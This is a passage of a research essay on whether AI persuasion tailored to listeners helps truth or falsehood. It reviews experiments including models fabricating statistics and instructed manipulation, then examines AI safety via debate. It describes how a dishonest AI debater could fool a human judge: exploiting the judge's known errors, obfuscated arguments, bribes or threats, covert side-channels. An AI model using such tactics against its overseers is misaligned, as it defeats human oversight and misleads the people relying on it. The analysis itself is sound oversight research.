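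Real persuaders also know much less about their readers than the model assumes. If a persuader knew the best argument only one time in five and otherwise guessed, t − f would shrink from −0.15 to −0.03. Knowing the best argument also matters less when there is room for several, as in a long conversation where a chatbot can use all nine. The false side may still gain from having more to say, but again that isn't a gain from tailoring.

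Costello and colleagues' truth constraint weakened the case for conspiracy theories without significantly weakening the case against them, as the model would predict. But their AI tailored its arguments on both sides throughout, so the constraint may have worked as it would on a fixed text, by leaving the false side with worse arguments on average.

### Correcting a particular mistake

The model treats all arguments alike, so it leaves out the best reason to expect tailoring to favour truth, which is that people can hold the same false belief for different reasons. Suppose Anna and Ben both think that antibiotics cure colds. Anna thinks so because she once took them for a cold and felt better three days later, and Ben because he thinks that viruses are a kind of bacteria. A leaflet on the difference between viruses and bacteria might convince Ben, but Anna needs to hear that most colds clear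 up within a week or so anyway. A doctor who asks them why they believe it can give each of them the explanation they need.

The gain from tailoring corrections to each person's mistake could be large. If four mistakes are equally common and a short leaflet can correct only one, the leaflet reaches a quarter of the people who are wrong, while tailored corrections could in principle reach them all. A longer leaflet covering all four mistakes would remove most of this gain, though some readers would stop before reaching their own.

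Someone who accepts a true claim for a good reason has no mistake to correct, so a persuader for the false side has to create one. But many people believe true things for bad reasons. Someone might think antibiotics don't cure colds only because colds are too mild to need them. Questions that reveal people's mistakes can also reveal gaps in their knowledge like this one, and a dishonest persuader could then reply, accurately, that doctors prescribe antibiotics for some mild infections. The person may then give up the correct belief because they have no other reason to hold it.

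This kind of tailoring depends much more on conversation than on profiles, which would contain almost nothing about why Anna trusts antibiotics. Some conversational tactics, such as flattery, should help both sides equally.

There is a little indirect evidence that tailoring helps truth. In the conspiracy experiments, debunking produced very large changes in belief more often than promotion did, and Costello and colleagues suggest that truth may have an advantage in producing changes of that size. This pattern would appear if some beliefs rested on a single mistake that the AI happened to correct, but also if a few theories were easy to refute, in which case a generic rebuttal would have done as well.

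### What economists say about selective disclosure

Economists have long studied persuaders who can't lie but can choose which facts to reveal. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1985) asked when a decision maker can learn the truth from people with a stake in the decision.

Sometimes one interested party is enough to bring out the truth. Suppose a seller can hide a laptop's official test score, which runs from 0 to 10, but can't change it. Sceptical buyers assume that a hidden score is bad, so sellers with a 10 reveal theirs. Buyers then know that a hidden score is at most 9, so sellers with a 9 reveal theirs, and so on down the scale until hiding a score achieves nothing.

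This works only if the seller can't fake the score and the buyer knows that the score exists and matters, and that the seller wants a sale. Milgrom and Roberts found that if the decision maker is unsophisticated or poorly informed, competition between interested parties isn't generally enough to bring out the truth either. Competition can make up for these weaknesses if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, or if the decision maker is trying to serve the parties' welfare. Gentzkow and Kamenica restate the central condition as requiring that, whatever the facts are, somebody wants them known.

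Someone talking to a single persuasive chatbot may have none of these protections. The chatbot can make things up, the listener may not know what it is leaving out, and nobody is there to argue the other side.

Hoffmann, Inderst and Ottaviani (2020), in *Persuasion Through Selective Disclosure*, studied what changes when a seller knows the audience. In their model, a product has two features, and the seller can show the buyer only one. The product's value to the buyer is the sum of the two features' values, which are independent and follow the same distribution. A seller who knows nothing about the buyer shows a feature at random. A seller with personal data shows the feature that this buyer will like more. A ski resort, for example, might advertise its family activities to parents and its parties to young snowboarders.

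This is the best-of-n model with n = 2, plus a buyer who may or may not realise that the seller is showing the better feature. Suppose each feature is worth between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and the seller shows one worth 0.8. An unwary buyer assumes the other feature is average and values the product at 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3. A wary buyer realises that the other feature must be worth less than 0.8, guesses 0.4, and values the product at 1.2. On average, wary buyers' estimates are correct, while unwary buyers' estimates are 0.17 too high.

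Wary buyers do better when the seller shows the better feature than when the seller shows one at random, at least when the values follow a log-concave distribution (a broad class that includes the normal and the uniform). They know that the hidden feature is worth no more than the one shown, so if the one shown is worth only 0.3, they know that both are poor. Unwary buyers may gain or lose from this selection. When every value is equally likely, their extra good purchases exactly offset their extra bad ones. With a symmetric, single-peaked distribution, they gain if their alternative is better than the average product and lose if it is worse. Hoffmann and colleagues also found that the unwary buyer's mistake doesn't affect the choice between evenly matched sellers, since all of their products look too good.

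So knowing the audience doesn't have to mislead anyone, as long as persuaders can't lie and listeners allow for the fact that persuaders choose what to tell them. But the model fits shopping better than questions of fact. A feature that appeals to a buyer is worth more to that buyer, but liking an argument doesn't make it better evidence. The model also assumes that sellers can't invent a third feature.

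Wariness helps less when some persuaders lie and listeners can't tell which. In the earlier illustration, listeners could subtract 0.40 from the best argument's score if they knew the persuader had chosen it from nine, or 0.25 if they knew the persuader had chosen it from three. Listeners who don't know would have to subtract the same amount in both cases, which makes all persuasion less effective but leaves falsehood with its lead of 0.15.

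### Tailoring with fabricated statistics

*Tailored Truths* (Timm, Talele and Haimes, 2025), a small study, comes closest to an experiment that tests both true and false claims, each with and without tailoring. Its 33 participants each took part in six exchanges on questions such as whether to limit space tourism, and rated their agreement on a seven-point scale before and after each one. In four exchanges, they defended their view in a three-round debate with GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model. In the other two, they read a fixed argument.

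GPT-4o-mini debated in four ways. In the first, the researchers only asked it to change the participant's mind. In the second, they told it to use statistics and let it invent them if real ones didn't exist. In the third, they gave it the participant's age, gender, profession, education, main country of residence and scores on a short personality test. In the fourth, three copies of the model worked together out of the participant's view. One suggested how to approach the participant, one supplied statistics, invented if necessary, and one wrote the reply.

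The table shows how many points participants moved toward the model's side.

| | No profile | With a profile | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary arguments | 0.78 | 0.48 | −0.30 |
| Fabricated statistics allowed | 0.82 | 1.15 | +0.32 |

A profile seemed to weaken the ordinary arguments and strengthen those that could include fabrications. The two effects differ by 0.63 points, in the direction that the best-of-n model predicts when one side can invent evidence. But a rough calculation that treats the four averages as independent puts the 95% interval for this difference at about −0.3 to 1.5. (The same people took part in all four kinds of debate, so the real interval may be narrower.)

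Timm and colleagues suggest that the model with a profile but no statistics spent too much of its reply sympathising with participants and restating their views. The model with statistics but no profile sometimes chose figures that didn't suit the participant. For example, it quoted what disclosure would cost companies to someone who wanted them to disclose their effects on the climate. With both, the model could choose more suitable figures. When a teacher worried about censorship on social media, one copy of the model pointed out the worry and another supplied a survey in which 62% of users said that moderation led to healthier discussion. An honest persuader could have cited that figure only if a real survey had found it.

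That example shows how inventing evidence could make tailoring more powerful, but the experiment can't establish that it does. Only the debates that combined a profile with statistics used three copies of the model, and the copies' private discussion may have improved the arguments by itself. More importantly, the debate topics were matters of opinion. The experiment compares ordinary evidence with evidence the model could fabricate, not true claims with false ones, so its 0.63 points are not an estimate of t − f.

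### Tailoring on the side of truth

*Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (Proma, Pate and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment that had only a truthful persuader. The researchers recruited 1,265 people around the 2024 American presidential election. Participants rated how strongly they believed a political statement on a five-point scale, read three other answers and then rated it again. In the control group, all three answers came from other participants. In the treatment group, one came from a bot that used GPT-4o-mini.

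The researchers told the bot whether each statement was true. Their system used each participant's demographics and personality to predict which news outlets the person preferred and whether an appeal to authority, feeling or evidence would suit them. It then searched about 72,600 news articles for relevant facts and rewrote them in that style. For example, in reply to the false statement that recent inflation affects only Americans under 50, one version cited CNN in a firm tone, while another cited *The Economist* and began by calling the mistake understandable.

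Participants who saw the bot's answer moved 0.35 points toward the truth, compared with 0.10 for those who saw only other participants' answers. The bot therefore added about 0.25 points, with 0.23 when the statement was true and 0.27 when it was false. The bot always argued for the correct answer, supporting true statements and disputing false ones, so these two figures don't compare persuasion toward the truth with persuasion toward falsehood.

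The experiment tested only tailored arguments for the truth. Without a generic bot for comparison, it can't show whether tailoring helped, and there are some reasons to doubt that it did. The bot was more effective in the 241 rounds where it cited outlets with different political leanings than in the 962 where it cited outlets with only one, though the researchers did not assign this at random. If people were persuaded mainly because the bot cited outlets they preferred, we might expect the opposite. Some replies were also poor. In response to a statement about American population growth since 2020, one reply explained that the pandemic was receding, and another disputed a different statement. The bot's clear verdict and its mention of a news outlet may have persuaded people as much as its arguments did.

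Gabriel, Lyu and colleagues (2024) came closer to measuring t in *MisinfoEval*. They showed Americans true and false news headlines, labelled with the correct verdict and an explanation written by GPT-4. Some explanations were generic. For others, the researchers asked GPT-4 to appeal to a reader of a given gender, race, age, education level and political outlook. They counted an explanation as a match if at least two of these five characteristics fitted the actual reader, and no explanation matched on more than three.

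Readers rated matching explanations 2.90 out of 4 for helpfulness on average, compared with 2.71 for generic ones and 2.61 for tailored ones that didn't match. In a further test with 157 participants, those who saw matching explanations judged 85.9% of headlines correctly, against 76.7% in the comparison group.

This looks like a tailoring gain of 9 percentage points, but the paper describes the comparison group inconsistently, in one place as seeing untailored explanations and in another as seeing explanations tailored to the wrong reader. If the explanations were tailored to the wrong reader, some or all of the 9 points may be harm from the mismatch. In an earlier part of the research, people who saw generic GPT-4 explanations judged 93.9% of headlines correctly. The two parts used different participants, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they hardly suggest that generic explanations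 limit people's accuracy.

Even a clear result would apply only to debunking and fact-checking in which the model is given the correct verdict in advance. Gabriel and colleagues found faulty reasoning in 24% of the generic explanations, even though GPT-4 had been given the conclusion to reach. Readers may have followed the label rather than the reasoning. Much of the tailoring also consisted of style changes based on stereotypes. Describing the reader as educated made the text harder to read, while describing the reader as liberal instead of conservative barely changed its length, readability or formality.

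A better way to tailor fact-checks may be to write several and choose among them. *Same Verdict, Different Readers* (2026) describes a system that generates candidate explanations, audits each one, and then selects one using a simulated reader's preferences. This is effectively best-of-n selection for the true side. The explanation a simulated reader prefers may not change real readers' minds.

The donation appeals in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* also count as honest, because their writers had instructions to avoid false claims. But whether to donate has no true or false answer, so any gain from tailoring those appeals doesn't count as t here.

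### Tailoring on the side of falsehood

Tailored falsehoods are harder to study because people have to be exposed to disinformation. *Evaluation of LLM Vulnerabilities to Being Misused for Personalized Disinformation Generation* (2024) tested whether six language models could write false articles for particular kinds of readers. Other models did most of the grading, and people checked a smaller sample, partly to limit how much disinformation they had to read. The paper didn't test whether tailoring makes people believe the articles, so it provides no data on whether tailoring helps falsehood more than truth.

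*On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* (Ju, Chen and colleagues, 2025) avoided the problem by using AI models as listeners. One model tried to convince another of a falsehood, such as that the German writer Eugen Roth worked in Paris rather than Munich. When the persuaders chose their own approach, they were repetitive and mostly failed. The researchers then gave them eleven strategies, including appealing to authority, flattering the listener, repeating the claim and offering a large number of arguments.

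No strategy worked best in every case. Citing a made-up scholarly authority convinced GPT-4o of the claim about Roth, while a long list of arguments did not. The reverse was true for the claim that an English artists' society conducts its business in Thai. Ju and colleagues then collected cases where one strategy succeeded and another failed on the same claim, and trained three open models to prefer the successful strategy. After training on 3,000 examples, the models were more persuasive with most of the strategies and used a wider range of them without prompting.

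This is an example of the best-of-n mechanism, and it required only a record of what had worked before. But the models learned which strategies suit each claim, not each listener, so the result isn't quite tailoring as defined here. The researchers also didn't train the models to argue for true claims, which might have benefited just as much. Strategies that mislead language models also may not work on people.

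In an experiment in *Sensed but Not Told*, the effect of deceptive arguments varied with the listener's existing view, knowledge of the topic and interest in it. But these differences may only show that some people are easier to deceive than others, which would help a liar choose whom to address but not how to tailor an argument to each person.

### When the model has permission to manipulate

Google DeepMind ran the largest of the experiments that vary how scrupulous the persuader is. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro model on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, a choice between two fictitious investment funds or a choice between two fictitious food supplements.

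About a third of the participants read six cards that favoured one side. The others talked with Gemini, which had a hidden goal of persuading them. For half of these conversations, the researchers told Gemini to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear and guilt. For the other half, they told it not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone.

On the policy questions, 30.3% of Gemini's messages contained a manipulative tactic when it was told to manipulate, compared with 8.8% when it was told not to deceive. Yet the two versions changed people's views about equally often, and both did so more often than the cards. On the investment questions, the manipulative version was better at strengthening views that people already leaned toward, but no better at reversing opposing ones. On the supplements, it reversed opposing views more often than the version told not to deceive. Overall,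 manipulation had no consistent benefit.

This is only weak evidence against the idea that a persuader with more tactics available will always do better, because being told to use certain tactics is different from being free to use whatever works best. In the policy conversations, appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief, while disparaging other people and casting doubt on the listener's surroundings were associated with more. A persuader who tailored well would have kept the tactics that worked on each person and dropped the rest, but Gemini's instructions pushed it to use those too.

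The experiment can't provide data for any of the four cells. The policies were matters of opinion, and the two supplements were fictitious, so the only facts about which works better are those the researchers supplied. Gemini had no profiles of the participants. It could respond to what they said in conversation, but comparing the conversations with the cards can't separate the effect of this from the effects of the other differences between the two formats. Akbulut and colleagues list highly personalised techniques among the subjects for future work.

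### The missing comparison

None of these experiments fills all four cells, so none of them can be used to calculate t − f.

| Experiments | Cells filled | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations about quiz questions, reasoning problems and conspiracy theories | True and false claims, both with conversational tailoring | Untailored arguments for the same claims |
| Debates with fabricated statistics | None strictly, since the claims were opinions | Claims with known answers, and a single method of writing the arguments |
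| Political statements in a social network | True side, tailored | A generic bot and a dishonest one |
| Explanations of news headlines | True side, tailored, and possibly untailored | False explanations, and a clear comparison group |
| Falsehoods argued to AI models | False side, with strategies fitted to the claim | Human listeners, true claims, and tailoring to the listener |
| Google DeepMind's manipulation experiments | None | Claims with known answers, and a generic conversation |

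The bare hints that some students got instead of a conversation don't count as untailored arguments, because they contained no argument.

Filling the gap with results from other experiments might suggest, perhaps wrongly, that tailoring favours falsehood. When the AI could invent evidence, the conspiracy conversations moved people about equally far in both directions, so in the notation used earlier, (T − F) + (t − f) was close to zero. Truth seemed to have a clear advantage in messages that were the same for everyone, which would make T − F positive. Subtracting the second result from the first would make t − f negative.

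The subtraction doesn't work, because the two sets of experiments differ in much more than tailoring. The writers of the static messages had to use false information even when it weakened their case, while the AI in the conversations could use real facts whenever they helped. Participants in the conspiracy experiments had also picked theories they found hard to judge. If they had read generic arguments about the same theories, the true side might have had no advantage either, in which case t − f would be about zero.

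Other research on the size of the tailoring gain puts a rough limit on t − f. If tailoring never backfires, t and f are both at least zero, and they can't differ by more than twice their average. In the British political experiments, giving a model extra information about its listener increased its persuasive effect by an average of 0.43 points out of 100. If the average were the same for questions of fact, t and f could differ by at most 0.86 points, about a tenth of the effect of an untailored conversation in those experiments.

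That limit applies only to tailoring based on information the model has before the conversation starts. Tailoring during the conversation could have much larger effects, in either direction, and is best suited to finding people's particular mistakes. The limit also doesn't hold if tailoring backfires for one side, as it may have for the ordinary arguments in Timm and colleagues' debates.

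## Why does AI safety via debate expect honesty to win?

In most of the experiments so far, listeners heard from one persuader at a time. Debate adds an opponent who gains by exposing a false argument. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions whose answers people can't check by themselves.

In a debate, two AI systems see the same question and each gives an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the winner, and may be told to choose the debater who said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum. In training, a model repeatedly debates copies of itself (self-play) and is rewarded for winning, much as earlier systems learned Go. Because judges' time is expensive, a second model trained to predict their verdicts can decide most of the debates.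 After training, people can ask the model for an answer without holding a debate.

"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a person asking where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no good reply, Bob wins. They never discuss beaches or prices, but a strong debater with a better objection would have used it, so the short exchange is evidence that the objections left out were no better.

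Irving and colleagues base the proposal on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". This claim could hold even if truth gives no advantage to someone arguing unopposed. If it holds, they hope training will end with both debaters telling the truth as convincingly as they can. Both may give the same answer, so neither has to lie. But they say only experiments can show whether the claim holds in a given setting.

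### How a weak judge could settle a hard question

Suppose Alice says how many prime numbers there are below a trillion. The judge can test whether one number is prime, but can't test a trillion of them. So Alice must also say how many primes are in the lower half of the range and how many in the upper half. If her total is wrong, at least one of these counts is wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and after about 40 rounds they disagree about a single number, which the judge tests. If Alice's total was right, Bob never has a false count to point to.

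Irving and colleagues use complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them, to show how far this method could go. They replace the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Alone, it can solve the problems in the class P. If Alice can give it a proof to check, it can also settle those in NP, whose solutions are easy to verify. Letting Bob reply, then Alice, and so on, extends its reach further. Alice wins if she can say something such that, whatever Bob replies, she can say something else such that, whatever Bob replies to that, the judge finally rules for her. In symbols, with H for the judge's verdict, q for the question and each x for a statement, this is

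∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …)

where ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the problems that fit this pattern are exactly those in PSPACE, which a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Perfect play in Go with a limit on turns is one example. The theorem is that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for whom the best play by both debaters leads to the right answer.

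The judge needs to read only a small part of the debate. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, proved that the number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. One debater writes out a whole computation, the other points to a step, and the judge checks that step. For a circuit with about a million logic gates, 23 bits are enough. This saves a lot of human time, but it makes the outcome depend on one small judgment about a step that a debater chose.

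These proofs assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge is, as Irving and colleagues put it, "limited but free of error". The theorem also allows a different judge for each problem, but in practice we have to use the people available. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and didn't expect real systems to solve everything in PSPACE. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) goes further and argues that any theory of such oversight should put learning at its centre.

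### What changes when the judge is a particular person

Suppose a dispute can narrow to any of 100 small points, and the judge gets 98 of them right and 2 wrong. If the point were chosen at random, the judge would decide correctly 98% of the time. But the debaters influence the choice, and a dishonest debater who knew which 2 points the judge gets wrong and could always steer the dispute to one of them would always win. If the steering worked in only a tenth of debates and the point were random in the rest, the judge's accuracy would still fall to about 88%.

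Tailoring matters only if different judges have different weak points, since otherwise the same trick works on all of them.

Whether the honest debater can win depends partly on who chooses which point to challenge. Suppose Alice is lying, Bob is honest, and Bob chooses which of her points to challenge. If her lie needs only one false point, she can make it one of the two that the judge gets wrong, and Bob loses. If it needs three, the judge must get at least one of them right, and Bob can challenge that one. A lie that needs many false points is therefore hard to hide, even from a flawed judge.

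Now suppose Alice is honest and Bob isn't. All 100 of her points are true, and Bob only has to challenge one of the 2 that the judge will wrongly reject. Alice might split that point into steps the judge can follow, or explain the mistake the judge is about to make. She might also find an argument that doesn't use either point. Self-play should teach the honest side as much about the judge as it teaches the dishonest side, but that won't help Alice if her answer depends on a point the judge will reject no matter what she says.

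In a small experiment, Irving and colleagues used an image classifier as the judge. Two debaters saw a handwritten digit, each claimed it was a particular number, and they took turns revealing pixels to the judge, six in total. They couldn't lie about a pixel but could choose misleading ones. The judge named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time when given six random pixels. When the debaters chose the pixels, the honest one won on 88.9% of images.

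Debate made the judge much more accurate overall, and most of the lies that still worked exploited particular weaknesses. The judge's errors on random pixels were fairly widely spread, but the successful lies were mostly about 8s and 9s. It was especially easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. The rules probably contributed to this, because debaters could reveal only pixels that were part of the digit, so an honest debater couldn't point to the gap that distinguishes a 5 from an 8.

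More recent theory can allow for a judge who makes mistakes. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) states its guarantees in terms of how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. For such a guarantee to hold when arguments are tailored to one person, these error rates would have to hold for the checks that the AI steers that person toward, not just for randomly chosen ones.

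### Judges who already believe the lie

Irving and colleagues discuss belief bias, the human tendency to judge an argument by whether it fits what one already believes rather than by its logic. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge already accepts, Bob may be unable to overcome it, because his reply may rely on premises that both debaters accept but the judge doesn't.

"AI safety via debate" suggests that above some level of judging ability, only the debaters' abilities limit what debate can do. People may not reach that level, in which case using several judges, choosing better ones or training them might help. The paper also expects the best debaters to try to influence the judge's belief bias. This would help honesty if the bias is easier to reduce than to amplify, and hurt it otherwise.

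This is close to asking whether tailoring helps the true side more than the false one. In the conversations that Jones and colleagues studied, most people who were sure of a wrong answer switched to the truth when an AI adviser argued for it. That gives some reason for hope, but nobody was arguing for the answer these people already believed.

### When even a good judge isn't enough

Kovařík and Carey (2019) built a formal model of debate in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*. The two debaters know everything about the world, answer at the same time and then argue in turn. The debate's error is the distance between the winning answer and the truth, and a debate "promotes truth" if the error is always zero when both sides play their best.

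They worked out the results for a simple version in which the world is a list of facts and each statement reveals one of them. Lying about a fact doesn't pay, because the opponent can point out the lie and the judge can check it. Each debater makes N statements, and the winner is the one whose answer is closer to the judge's final belief. The judge starts with accurate probabilities and updates them correctly on each fact, except for ignoring that the debaters chose which facts to reveal. (Hoffmann and colleagues' unwary buyers make the same mistake.)

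If the answer depends on no more facts than each debater has time to reveal, the honest debater can reveal them all and win. If it depends on even one more, the judge's error can be as large as possible. Suppose the question is whether all 11 locks in a building work, they all do, and each debater can reveal ten facts. The honest debater shows that ten locks work, and the dishonest one reveals only irrelevant facts. The judge then has to guess about the eleventh lock, and if unchecked locks usually turn out to be broken, the false answer wins.

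Debate fails on other questions because the judge's opinion never settles. If the question is whether a committee cast an odd number of yes votes, each yes vote that a debater reveals can reverse the judge's opinion, so the result may depend on who speaks last. Kovařík and Carey suggest testing for this by reversing the order of speakers. If the result changes a lot, the debate is probably not tracking the truth. A dishonest debater can also keep raising objections that sound serious and take several turns to answer, until the judge runs out of patience.

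Debate does better when the arguments are independent pieces of evidence, because the judge can add up their strengths, measured in log odds. But a short debate can still favour the wrong side. Suppose a true claim has nine pieces of evidence for it, worth 1 unit each, and three against it, worth 2 units each. The full evidence favours the claim by 9 to 6, but if each side has time for only three arguments, the judge hears 3 units for it and 6 against.

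Kovařík and Carey mostly leave biased judges to later work. They suggest modelling a biased judge as a person who starts with the wrong probabilities, and say that the failures they found in worst cases "might become the norm" with such a judge. In their model, a wrong starting belief does no harm once a debater has revealed everything the answer depends on, provided the judge hadn't ruled out the truth from the start. But it matters when something stays hidden, so the debater who talked about carpets would do best before a judge who is unusually suspicious of locks. Kovařík and Carey also warn that a debater might find a "bug" in the judge, or use bribes or threats, which would only have to be believable.

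### Lies that nobody can locate

The complexity result has another weakness, which would remain even if the judge never made a mistake. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates between people about physics problems. They found that a dishonest debater could often construct a long argument that both sides knew was wrong somewhere, although neither knew where. They call these obfuscated arguments.

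Suppose the question is whether a very large number has any prime factors smaller than itself. The honest debater runs a standard test, which shows that such factors exist but doesn't find them. The dishonest debater says there are no factors below some number X and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't tell which without factoring the number, and that may be far too hard. The dishonest debater can keep dividing the ranges until the argument has thousands of steps, nearly all of them true.

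The honest debater can only reply that there must be a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest debater can say the same about a long and correct argument. Every step of the honest argument is right, and so is almost every step of the dishonest one, so the judge can't distinguish them by checking a few steps.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular example would fool a judge, since the two arguments look so different. But as far as they could tell, for every physics problem they studied, they could construct obfuscated arguments that were hard to tell from honest ones. One method is to keep adding subclaims that are about 50% likely to be true if the answer being defended is false. In their logical example, exactly one of the argument's four steps is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. Further rounds make the chance that any given step is false as small as the debater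 likes.

This undermines the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The PSPACE theorem avoids the problem by assuming that the honest debater has unlimited computing power, which would make the false step easy to find. For debaters with realistic computing limits, Barnes and Christiano concluded that we can essentially trust only conclusions the debaters have the resources to verify in full.

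### Letting the honest side be unsure

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a form of debate that changes what the honest side has to do. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each subclaim is true, but doesn't have to find the false one. Alice then chooses a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until they reach something a person can judge. If Alice got the direction right, she earns more the further off Bob was.

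Suppose Alice's argument has 100 steps and one is false, but neither she nor her opponent Bob knows which. Bob can reject her conclusion outright by saying that exactly one step is false and that each has a 1% chance of being the false one. Whichever step Alice picks is probably true, and Bob gave it a 99% chance of being true, so he is off by only 1 percentage point and she earns almost nothing.

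A dishonest Bob could spread his doubts over 100 true steps in the same way, so the method works only for arguments that don't depend on every step being right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong. If a conclusion needs all 100 steps, ρ is 100, and 1% doubt about each step can be enough to reject the conclusion.

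By contrast, suppose the claim is that most studies of a drug find it effective, and two-thirds of them do. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong to eliminate the majority, so ρ is 4. To reject the claim completely, Bob would have to give at least one study a 25% chance of being wrong. If the studies are sound, Alice can point to that estimate and earn a substantial reward.

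Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can win if she has a stable argument and can answer every subclaim in it. They also prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover, even one who obfuscates, with computing power not too much greater than the prover's. The second guarantee doesn't need stability, so an unstable argument loses even if it is correct. This rules out many mathematical proofs, for which they suggest using proof-checking software instead. Alice also has to split each claim into only a few parts at a time, because the computation Bob needs can grow exponentially with the number of parts. (The 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint, which had defined stability differently.)

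*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) strengthened these guarantees. In its version of debate, Bob either shows that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors or picks a subclaim to challenge. If Alice falsely says that two-thirds of studies support her, she must be misreporting at least a quarter of the supposedly favourable ones, so Bob has at least a 25% chance of catching her by picking one at random. Honesty is then the best strategy on every question, not just on average, whatever the opponent does.

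None of this makes the judge more reliable. Both methods treat human judgment as a source of correct answers, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave systematic human errors to later work. In the last round of their method, Bob does best by predicting what the judge will say, so if the judge is predictably wrong about a point, the winning estimate is wrong too. In Li and colleagues' version, a dishonest Bob who knows the judge could challenge a true subclaim that the judge will reject, instead of choosing one at random.

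Stability helps a little with this. If 67 studies out of 100 support a claim, a judge's mistakes about 2 of them can't overturn the majority. But debaters who choose what evidence to present could still build a case around the judge's mistakes.

Even if the judge always reached the right verdict, the debaters could choose among many true arguments for it. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, show mathematically that a debater can use this freedom to convey information about another question without losing the debate, and that the amount of information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. The judge might decide the original question correctly but form a slanted view of the other one.

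### Testing the premise on people

We can't use mathematics to work out how well people judge debates. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, argued that this would take experiments, and that AI researchers needed social scientists to help design them. They suspected that honest debaters would help a good judge become better, while a judge with strong biases might reward debaters who exploited those biases. They emphasised that how well people judge could depend on the type of question, the judges' training and the rules of the debate.

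Language models couldn't yet argue well enough in 2019, so Irving and Askell proposed using people as the debaters too. The experimenters would need to know the right answer, the judge would need to find the wrong one plausible, and the debaters would need to know more than the judge. The debaters would also need to be skilled, because even if beginners did better by being honest, that might change once they had practised lying.

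People can also show that they are lying in ways that an AI wouldn't. In an informal game, two people debated whether a hidden picture showed a cat or a dog, and each could reveal one pixel. The honest debater usually won. But a judge could spoil the game by asking both debaters to list as many details as possible in 15 seconds, which is hard for a person who has to make them up.

In another informal trial, experts debated a question in theoretical computer science before a judge who didn't know the subject. The judge misunderstood the question and sided with the liar. The mistake would have been easy to correct, but the honest debater didn't know what the judge was thinking. Irving and Askell let a judge ask questions during the next debate. Researchers have since run much larger experiments, many with AI debaters.

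## Do human judges pick the true side in AI debates?

The first tests of debate used people as both debaters and judges. They used QuALITY, a set of hard reading-comprehension questions about texts several thousand words long, because someone who has read the text knows far more than a judge who hasn't. In *Single-turn debate does not help humans answer hard reading-comprehension questions* (2022), Parrish and colleagues asked people who knew a text to write a convincing argument for the right answer to a question and another for a wrong one. Judges who hadn't read the whole text then chose between the two answers. The arguments did not make the judges more accurate, although well-chosen extracts from the text did. Parrish and colleagues then added a round of counterarguments, which didn't help either.

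Michael and colleagues had more success with longer exchanges, also between human debaters, in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). Judges could ask questions but could read only the short passages of the text that the debaters chose to quote. Judges picked the right answer 84% of the time.

### What an opponent adds

Judges might do just as well without a debate, by questioning a single adviser. Michael and colleagues therefore compared debate with consultancy, in which one consultant argues for an assigned answer, correct half the time, and the judge decides whether to accept it. Like a debater, the consultant has read the text and can reveal quotations from it. Only the opponent is missing, so the gap in accuracy between the two formats measures what an opponent adds. Judges were right 74% of the time in consultancies, 10 percentage points less than in debates.

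Suppose judges side with the consultant in a share r of cases when the consultant is right and a share w when the consultant is wrong. Their accuracy is then

(r + 1 − w)/2 = 1/2 + (r − w)/2

A judge who believes every consultant or none scores 50%. A higher score means the judge believed right consultants more often than wrong ones. Consultancy therefore tests one-sided persuasion, as the quiz conversations do, and in both, what the judge already knows contributes to the score. Consultancy also resembles how people use AI today. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out that the overseer of a model in use is often one person deciding whether to accept one model's answer.

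Michael and colleagues also looked at why judges went wrong. In 52% of errors in consultancies, the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence. In a debate, an opponent who has read the text can quote the missing passage. In debates, 46% of errors came from mistakes by the honest debater. Michael and colleagues inferred that more skilled advocates would make debate more accurate and consultancy less accurate.

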